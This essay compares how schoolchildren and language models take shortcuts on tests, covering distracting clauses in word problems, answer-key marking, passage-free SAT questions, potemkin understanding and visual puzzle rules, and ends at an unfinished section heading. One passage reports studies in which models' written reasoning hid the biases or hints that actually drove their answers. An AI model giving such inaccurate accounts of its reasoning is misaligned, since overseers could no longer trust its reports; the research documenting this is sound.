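Textbook problems seldom contain a number that the solver should ignore. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on problems that do. They took a well-known set of primary school word problems, varied the names and numbers, and added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

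| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The mistakes followed patterns. For example, models often turned the word "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context. One problem was to work out what a shopper should pay at today's prices, and it included the fact that prices had been 10% lower last year. The strongest model in the table, o1-preview, took 10% off. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause mostly didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, which contained only the information needed, rather than reasoning formally.

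*GSM-Symbolic* didn't test people on the altered problems, and the captain studies suggest that some schoolchildren would have subtracted the kiwis too. A solver could also reasonably guess that a clause in a word problem is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* makes this argument based on a new test.

### What newer models do with the extra clause

Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, never released the altered problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems. Models lost about as much accuracy on these as in 2024. The post then kept only the 117 problems whose new clauses GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant. On those problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0 to 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

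Some of the rejected clauses could reasonably confuse anyone. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were found on review to be worth two points, not three. One clause that passed was a discount for buying 50 or more of an item, in a problem where the customer buys fewer.

But using GPT-5.5 to decide which clauses are ambiguous is a problem, because if models tend to treat a certain kind of clause as relevant, it may share that tendency and remove the problems that reveal it. Opus also audited the clauses for the post. The two models agreed only weakly on which to keep (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the drop disappeared with either selection. A better check would be to give all 945 problems to people and see which clauses change their answers. The result shows that these models can ignore a number that plainly doesn't apply. It doesn't show whether they were wrong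 to act on the other clauses, though I would still count the answer of 185 kiwis as a mistake.

Other recent tests gave less favourable results. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, includes examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worked irrelevant details into their solutions, often reaching wrong answers, though the examples don't establish how common this is. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues generated problems from diagrams of the required steps, so they knew exactly which facts mattered. Models were still sensitive to the irrelevant ones. Training on problems with strong distractors improved their accuracy, even on kinds of problem they hadn't been trained on. This fits the idea that ordinary training data contain too few problems with numbers the solver should ignore.

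### Where the extra clause does its damage

A pupil who subtracts the small kiwis might have misread the story, chosen the wrong operation or made an arithmetic slip. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for where such errors arise in Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers.

Simple classifiers were first trained to read information from the model's internal state just before it gave its answer. Up to about layer 22, a classifier could detect names and things from the story with 78% accuracy. After that it did no better than chance. The numbers needed for the calculation became readable at layer 40, and the final answer by layer 80.

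A classifier could not identify the model's plan of operations because a problem can have several correct plans. Qu and Gomes instead used two problems with the same story, one of which needed an extra step. They gave the model the longer problem with a worked solution that was complete only for the shorter one, then replaced its internal state at the end of the solution with the state from the shorter problem. If that state already contained a plan, the model should treat the solution as finished. The swap had 8% of its full effect at layer 30 and 88% by layer 36, so the model selects its operations at around this depth.

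The irrelevant clause interfered at this planning stage. Qu and Gomes traced the interference to a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some of these heads made the wrong plan more likely, and others made it less likely. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures.

When Qu and Gomes changed the heads, the answers changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, reports that a small reasoning model paid more attention to distracting text on the questions it got wrong, but the extra attention might have been a result of confusion and not its cause. Qu and Gomes's results also suggest that the model they studied doesn't jump from keyword to sum as Hegarty's weaker solvers did, since it discards the story's surface details before it plans. However, the classifiers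 examined only one position in the text, and the details may survive elsewhere.

### Sorting problems by what is in them

People learning physics also have to learn to look past the surface features of a problem. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates put problems with inclined planes in one group and problems with springs in another. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, so a block on a slope could go with a weight on a spring.

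In a physics textbook, the objects in a problem usually indicate which method to use, so a student who sees a slope and starts resolving forces will often be right. Chi and colleagues therefore wrote further problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. The novice they tested still sorted the problems by object. The groups were very small, and sorting problems is different from solving them, but the second set of problems is a good shifted test.

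Qu and Gomes made a measurement similar to a sorting task by comparing a model's internal states on pairs of problems. From layer 22 on, the states for problems with different outlines became less alike, while those for problems with the same outline stayed alike. The model may be sorting problems as experts do, but it could also be grouping them by wording, because two problems with the same outline share nearly all their wording except names and numbers. Chi and colleagues' second test, which includes problems that read alike but need different principles and problems that read differently but need the same one, would settle this.

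### Benny's rules

A wrong rule can go uncorrected for years if the marker accepts the answers it produces. In 1973, Stanley Erlwanger described a 12-year-old called Benny, whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. In his course, pupils worked alone through booklets and moved on when they scored 80% on a test, which an aide marked against a key.

Erlwanger asked Benny to explain his work. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 5/10 became 1.5. By the same rule, 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5, and this didn't bother him. To multiply 0.7 by 0.5, he multiplied 7 by 5 and counted two decimal places, which gave him 0.35. He also counted two decimal places when adding, so 0.3 + 0.4 came to 0.07.

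Counting decimal places works for every multiplication but not for sums like that one. On a test with eight multiplications and two such additions, Benny would score 80% and move on.

Marking didn't correct Benny, because he had an explanation for being marked wrong. The key listed one form of each answer, so the aide could mark him wrong for writing 2/4 where the key had 1/2. He knew that the two are equal, and he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably also correct and just not the ones on the key. He came to see mathematics as a search for the form on the key.

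Wrong rules like Benny's are common. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed in 1978 that many children's subtraction mistakes come from consistent faulty procedures. In one, the child always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. This gives the right answer to 58 − 23, but gives 36 instead of 24 for 52 − 28. If the digits in the units column are random, the rule works there 55% of the time.

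Benchmarks for models often use an answer key too. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, like the 2024 tests it repeats, took the last number in each response as the answer. This is practical for marking thousands of responses, but it gives full credit for a right number reached by a bad method. Erlwanger found Benny's rules by asking him to explain. A model's explanation is less useful for finding its method, because the written steps may not match the process that produced the answer.

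### Tests with the passage missing

A more direct way to check whether a test rewards a proxy is to remove the material test takers are supposed to use. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages.

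The College Board then revised the test. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave 350 high school juniors the new questions without the passages. Education Week (1994) reported that the juniors beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* also reports scores much better than chance on the new test, and describes more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

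How these students found the answers is less clear. Those in Powers and Wilson's study often said they had looked for consistency among the questions on a passage and pieced together its theme. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed several of the critical studies and examined how much such clues from neighbouring questions help. Someone who reconstructs a missing passage from ten questions about it is using skills that good readers have. In *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and Lautenschlager stress that scores with and without the passages correlate strongly, and conclude that much of the test measures something other than understanding the passage. But the correlation could arise because vocabulary and reasoning help in both conditions, so it doesn't show that students who have the passage don't use it.

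Suchin Gururangan and colleagues did the equivalent for machines in 2018. They used sets of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence should have done no better than guessing.

| Set of sentence pairs | Second sentence only | Always giving the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 67% | 34% |
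| MultiNLI | about 53% | 35% |

The clues came from the people who wrote the sentences. For SNLI, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The quickest way to write a false sentence is often to add a "nobody" or say that someone is asleep, so the classifier could use these words as proxy features for contradiction. Systems that saw both sentences evidently used such clues too. One of the best had an accuracy of about 86% overall but 73% on the pairs that the simple classifier got wrong, though some of those pairs may have been harder for other reasons.

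In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four language models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test questions didn't seem to explain all of this. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, rather as Powers and Wilson's students did with the missing passages. In such cases it is hard to say whether the test taker has avoided the task or done a more difficult one.

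### Studying for the test

Proxies in a test can affect how people study for it. In 1976, Ference Marton and Roger Säljö asked Swedish students how they had read a text. Some had tried to remember its wording and facts, and others had tried to understand the author's argument. Educational researchers now call these surface and deep approaches to learning.

In 1998, Karen Scouller asked 206 education students how they had prepared for two assessments in the same course. They reported studying more superficially for a multiple-choice exam and more deeply for an essay. However, the essay was a take-home assignment, which allowed more time for thought, and the study relied on students' descriptions of their own habits. It is also hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of what the questions ask.

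In 2014, Jamie Jensen and colleagues compared two sections of a biology course that were taught in the same style but given different questions. One section's quizzes and exams mostly tested memory, while the other's required students to apply and analyse what they had learned. On a final exam with both kinds of question, the second section did better on both. So the content of the questions can change what students learn, and a multiple-choice format doesn't by itself limit a class to memorising.

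Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, had a small language model play several kinds of student through a simulated year of English grammar. The "surface" student did best on questions about recent material but badly on trap questions, which looked like earlier exercises but had different answers. A student with no assigned personality also did badly on the traps. For example, it reused "broken" from an earlier exercise where the new sentence needed "breaking". The surface student's results are weak evidence about people, since the model had instructions to behave that way. The other student's results are more interesting, but they come from one model with 7 billion parameters that "learned" by saving notes and retrieving them later.

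### Answering anyway

Pupils have good reasons to answer questions like the one about the captain. The teacher set the problem, so it presumably has an answer. They may lose marks for leaving a blank, and adding two numbers takes a few seconds. The French educationalist Guy Brousseau called such unspoken expectations between teacher and class the didactic contract. One child in the Grenoble study calculated an age of 20 from a problem about pencils in the child's own pocket. When the interviewer pointed out that this was wrong, the child agreed and blamed the interviewer for not giving the right numbers.

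Some of the causes in models are similar. In the text they learn from, a problem usually comes with a solution that uses the numbers provided. Later training often rewards a final answer that matches a key, so objecting to a problem gets no reward unless the trainers included problems where an objection is the right answer. And as with any error-correcting rule, training has little to correct when a habit gives the right answer.

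The parallel is weaker when it comes to what the learner believes. In the Grenoble classes, 29 pupils gave an age but also expressed doubt about the problem. One wrote that the captain was 26 and that there was no connection between sheep and a captain. Models can produce similar-looking answers. Chenrui Fan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models, given problems missing a necessary fact, often pointed out the gap early and then kept working at great length. But a researcher can look beyond a pupil's written answer to find out whether the pupil sees the absurdity. DeFranco and Curcio's pupils ordered enough minivans, and the child with the pencils knew his or her own age.

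## Stating a rule and being able to use it

The child with the pencils knew more than the written answer showed, but a learner can also know less than a good answer suggests. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it correctly said they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that no person would give this combination of answers, and that exams written for people may therefore reveal little about what a language model understands.

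### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can't ask about every possible haiku, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough to test whether a student understands the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, much as Benny misplaced his decimal points by following a wrong rule.

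To make this exact, they treat a concept as a way of sorting texts. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to the concept. For the haiku, *X* includes possible poems and possible definitions.

- An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each text in *X* a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct.
- *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. Every member except *f*\* is a human misunderstanding.
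- A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts such that if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

So a person who gets all the keystone questions right must have the concept right. Suppose, for example, that people hold only four views about haikus, and that a teacher can show them three poems with these syllable counts:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 6-5-6 |
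| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 (correct) | haiku | not | not |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 | not | haiku | not |
| Any three lines | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in all | haiku | not | haiku |

Someone who accepts all three-line poems, or who checks only the total number of syllables, will wrongly accept the 6-5-6 poem. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will correctly reject that poem but wrongly reject the real haiku. Both poems are needed to catch all three errors, and together they form a keystone set.

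A program might count syllables by counting groups of vowels in the spelling. It correctly finds one syllable in "frog" and two in "autumn", but it also finds two in "smiled". If neither of the teacher's poems contains a word like that, the program classifies both correctly, but it will still reject a valid haiku with "smiled" in it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story of Potemkin. Here *f* agrees with *f*\* on all of *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*. Each text that the program misclassifies is a potemkin.

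They show that a keystone set is a valid test for models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that a model might hold, equals *F*ₕ. This condition is stricter than necessary. The test would also work for a model that had only some of the human misunderstandings, or had strange ones that the keystone questions happened to expose. It fails only if the model could hold a wrong interpretation that gives the right answer to every question in *S*.

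The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so the interesting questions are factual, such as what misunderstandings models have and whether the questions teachers use are keystones for people. If some child counts vowels as the program does, the two poems are not a keystone set.

A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But people usually want the model to do other things, and its score is evidence that it can do them only if there are no potemkins.

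### Defining 32 concepts and then using them

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used a correct definition as the keystone. The researchers judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions correct.

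Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three ways:

- Classifying: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept. For each literary and game theory concept there were five true and five false examples. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- Generating: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
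- Editing: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. One task was to complete a haiku with a part missing.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Classifying looks like the hardest task only because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate. Random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, and they wanted it to score 1. They didn't double the other two rates, because random guessing wouldn't produce a sonnet. The models' score of 0.55 is therefore slightly closer to guessing than to perfect classification, but readers who mistake it for the share of wrong answers will think the models made twice as many errors as they did.

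Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rates at generating (0.23) and editing (0.29). DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models trained to write out long reasoning before answering, had the lowest failure rate at classifying (0.47) but tied for the highest at editing (0.52).

A model might have a slightly wrong idea of a concept and apply it consistently, or it might have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept and then, in a separate conversation, classify them. A model with a wrong but stable idea should answer consistently in both conversations. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, only about 1.5% (the paper again doubles these rates, to 0.64 and 0.03). DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about 2% of the time and still failed many of the tasks above,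 so incoherence can't be the main reason for its failures.

### Failing for some other reason

A learner can have the right concept and still fail to produce an example of it. A program may have the right rule for a haiku, three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but miscount the syllables when it writes one.

The extra conditions in the generation task make this more likely. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory item they attempted, but some of those prompts required all the numbers in the payoff table to be different. In a symmetric game, the two players face the same choices and payoffs with their roles swapped, so every number appears once for each player. If the condition covers both players' payoffs, no answer can meet it. This problem affects one concept in nine, and only about half of the relevant prompts included the condition, so it can't explain the overall result.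 But it shows that a model that fails this task hasn't always misunderstood the concept.

The Reddit posts have a different weakness, because the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a stranger's account of a quarrel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers differed from theirs on about 31% of those questions, yet it made no mistakes when writing examples of the same biases or editing a post to add or remove one. Either it was better at producing the biases than at recognizing them, or some of the posts were hard to judge.

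Human scores would help a lot here. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understand the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with a few selected examples and don't report giving the tasks to anyone. Human scores are often missing in this field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305.

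Mancoridis and colleagues address the objection that one definition is too small a test. In a simulation, they required some correct classifications as well as the definition before crediting a model with the keystone, and then checked whether it got ten further questions right. Longer keystones improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

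Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. A model writes new questions about a concept, answers them, and then grades its own answers, along with versions in which it has planted an error. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which the researchers call a lower bound on potemkins because a model may also overlook its own mistakes. Calling it a lower bound assumes that every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, but a model might instead fail to plant an error or make an arithmetic slip while grading.

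All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports a similar result from a single market game. In one set of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 37 of 135 cases but carried it out in only one. GPT-5-mini described it in 36 cases and acted correctly in 20. However, the figures suggest that GPT-5-mini failed to act on 28 of its 36 correct descriptions, and that most of its correct actions came in cases where it had not described the right strategy. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

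### People who know the definition

The argument also depends on the claim that a person who can define a concept can use it, which teachers have good reason to doubt. In 1989 Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus asked 271 Israeli college students and 36 teachers to define a mathematical function and to judge whether particular graphs and rules were functions. Many of those who gave the textbook definition, that each element of one set goes with exactly one element of another, ignored it when they judged the examples. They relied on other ideas, such as that a graph ought to be unbroken.

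Eric Mazur's physics students at Harvard could recite Newton's third law, that two bodies push on each other equally hard. But when he asked about a heavy truck hitting a light car, many thought the truck exerted the greater force. One student asked him whether she should answer the questions the way he had taught her or the way she thought about such things.

In these subjects a definition is not a keystone for people, because *F*ₕ contains interpretations on which someone accepts the right definition but misjudges the examples. So the failures Mancoridis and colleagues found don't by themselves show that models are unlike people. Models might still fail much more often than people after giving a correct definition, or make odder mistakes. A student who thinks that graphs must be unbroken, for example, will get the broken ones wrong for the same reason each time, and a model might not. Only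 a test of both people and models could show whether they differ in these ways.

### Zips, toilets and helicopters

People also overestimate how well they can explain how things work. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. In the first study, with 16 graduate students at Yale, the ratings fell by roughly a point. They fell further after a question about a crucial detail, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings hardly changed when people had to explain a procedure, such as baking biscuits, or tell the plot of a film, so the act of writing alone doesn't account for the drop.

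This finding is consistent with the idea behind keystones and in one way supports it. The participants misjudged their understanding until they tried to explain and noticed the gaps. Asking people to explain something is therefore a better test of their understanding than asking them to rate it.

But everyone in the study could presumably do up a zip. They had trouble explaining something they could use, whereas in potemkins a model fails to use a concept it can explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that in living things competence usually comes before comprehension. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) claims that language models reverse this order and can perfectly explain principles that they can't reliably carry out. "Perfectly" seems too strong, since about 6% of the definitions in the potemkin study were wrong. The reversal makes sense, though, because a language model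 learns from text, which contains many definitions, while a child does up zips for years before coming across a description of one.

### Reasons people give for their choices

Explaining a concept is also different from explaining one's own behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in 1977 that people are often wrong about the second. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers' choices were not spread evenly:

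| Position | Far left | Second | Third | Far right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

The shoppers explained their choices by the knit, the weave or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, so they report a cause that seems sensible. As evidence, they cited experiments in which outsiders who had only read about the situation guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. Similarly, the Chapmans' students saw a link between eyes and suspicion because they associated the two words.

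Critics replied that shoppers in the stocking study could not be expected to know that position had affected their choices. The researchers could see the effect only by comparing many shoppers. Each shopper made one choice and could not find out what he or she would have chosen if the stockings had been in another order.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by giving people a fact they could check. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed at the time in about 13% of the switched trials, or about 26% counting those who said later that they had suspected something.

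The others explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he had picked a woman because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers compared the reasons given after switched and unswitched trials and found little difference in how confident, detailed or emotional they were. They called the effect choice blindness. Some participants may have mentioned features that both faces shared, so not every explanation was necessarily invented. But earrings can't have guided the man's choice, and a listener couldn't have known that from the way he gave his reason.

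### What models leave out of their reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a test on language models that resembles the one with the stockings. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples, and reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then picked (A) more often, even when it was wrong. With this and other biases, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote out step-by-step reasoning for their answers, but when Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of answers that followed a bias, only one mentioned the bias.

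This design is stronger than the stocking study because a researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without the bias. The explanations omitted the bias and gave reasons for the wrong answer, sometimes based on a misreading of the question under which that answer would be correct.

Reasoning models do somewhat better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes the extra text these models write as looking like a paper trail of their thinking, and quotes a speaker who says that a lot of it can be deleted because it isn't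 useful. This suggests that not every line records a step the model needed.

Neither experiment shows what the model was doing instead. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic could see much of this for a simple sum in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two sets of components worked in parallel. One estimated that the total was somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1.

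The school method also gives 95, so anyone who compared the explanation with the answer would have found nothing wrong. The sum is a small example of the parallel mechanisms that Queloz and Beckmann describe, based partly on this kind of work. The model probably learned to add by being corrected on the totals, and separately learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain how they do it.

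Children can also calculate one way and report another. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern timed second-graders on problems like 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have done the arithmetic, but still said they had added and then subtracted. They did not report the shortcut, that the 5s cancel, until later. Since they eventually did, they seem to have had some access to what they were doing, though with a delay. Lindsey and colleagues found no such link between the model's calculation and its explanation for the sum they tested.

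So when people or models explain a choice, the explanation may be a plausible story rather than the real reason. This is less of a problem when they explain a concept. The man who liked earrings was wrong about why he made his choice, but he could still have been right about what an earring is.

### Coloured grids

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares stated rules with results on ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are similar to, but simpler than, those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to test general reasoning. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 basic concepts such as "inside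 and outside" or "above and below".

Beger and colleagues asked each model for the finished grid and for the rule in words, and used existing data from people who had done the same. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models got them either as pictures or as tables of digits, with a different digit for each colour. With one attempt at each task, people produced the right grid 73.0% of the time. OpenAI's o3, working from digits at medium effort, was right 77.1% of the time.

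The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended one fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect one doesn't fit them. When four of them independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two agreed on about 85%. The table covers only tasks where the grid came out right:

| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended | Incorrect | Couldn't classify |
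| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, from pictures | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3, from digits | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, from digits, with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from digits, with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from digits, with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

(Python here means that the model could write and run short programs.)

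In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and delete the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found all the colours that occurred least often, put their digits in order and took the second, which happened to be right. The digits are labels with no meaning in the puzzle, so a rule that uses their order relies on a proxy feature. Claude also identified the lowest shape in a stack by how thinly its colour was spread. That rule worked for the examples but would fail on a slightly different stack.

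The human figures are less certain than the models'. The original experimenters collected rules only from people who had solved the task, so the rules behind the other 27% of grids are unknown. Almost a fifth of these solvers' rules were missing or too unclear to sort. If those are left out, 91.1% of the human rules were intended. If all of them were in fact unintended or incorrect, the human total for those two kinds would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's 27% with Python. This is unlikely, since a person who solves a puzzle but describes the rule carelessly has probably used the intended rule, but the data don't exclude it.

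People also couldn't use the shortcut the models used most, because they never saw the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people working from tables of numbers might use some of the same rules, and say that nobody has tested this. The shares of unintended rules are enough to support their narrower claim that a high score on puzzles given as digits doesn't show that a model reasons with the concepts the puzzles were built around.

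A model's stated rule might be another plausible story. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that the model had actually produced, right or wrong. In the runs with Python, it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it worked from digits or pictures. A match is reassuring when the grid is wrong, because a rule invented afterwards from a textbook idea of the puzzle would not usually fit a peculiar mistake. A match proves less when the grid is right, as with 36 plus 59. Still, a model that had used the simple intended rule would be unlikely to report a convoluted one about colour digits. So the unintended rules probably describe what the model did fairly accurately, though some of the intended ones may not.

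A model may also give different rules for the same puzzle on different runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed, but each model's three rules fell in the same category on only about 55% of the grids.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

From pictures, the models did far worse. Without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right. With it, the figure was 29.2%, as the model could use image-processing software to read the grid. Yet it stated the intended rule much more often than it produced the right grid, and so did the other two:

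| Model, from pictures with Python | Intended rule | Right grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

These cases look like potemkins as the potemkin paper defines them, because the model states the rule and then misapplies it. But the researchers could often see what had gone wrong. Between 49% and 77% of the responses based on pictures contained a visual error, such as misjudging the size of the grid or placing an object slightly off. A person wearing the wrong glasses might make the same errors. The model seems to have had the concept, although its score didn't reflect that.

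The length of the answer may also matter. Working from digits, o3 beat people 80% to 61% on counting puzzles, where the answer is usually a small grid. On puzzles that involve removing stray marks from a large pattern, people got 89% and o3 got 46.7%. Those puzzles require reproducing nearly the whole grid, and a single wrong cell counts as failure. However, o3 and the other models also used an especially large share of unintended rules on them, so long answers weren't the only difficulty.

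This is a reason to be careful with both kinds of score. Failing to use a rule is good evidence of misunderstanding only if the tester has ruled out trouble with seeing, counting or writing out the answer. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly didn't rule these out, and Beger and colleagues could do so only because they were able to compare the rule, the grid and a record of the visual errors.

### Newer models and the same digits

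Beger and colleagues didn't test later models on ConceptARC. Newer models score far higher than their predecessors on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model. A model that scores this high must rarely use rules that fail on the test grids, but an unintended rule can still give the right grid, as Claude's did with the middle colour. Only an analysis of the rules, or a test on which shortcuts fail, could show how the newer models solve the puzzles.

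Beger and colleagues made a first attempt at such a test with GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran each version twice:

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder successor) | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

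They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits, and that the model may also be using number shortcuts like those they found in the stated rules. These are different problems, because a model that had simply seen many grids written in digits would have trouble with question marks even if it never used the order of the digits. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would distinguish between them, because the grids would still look familiar but a rule like "take the larger number" would stop working.

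## Whether people and models go wrong on the same questions

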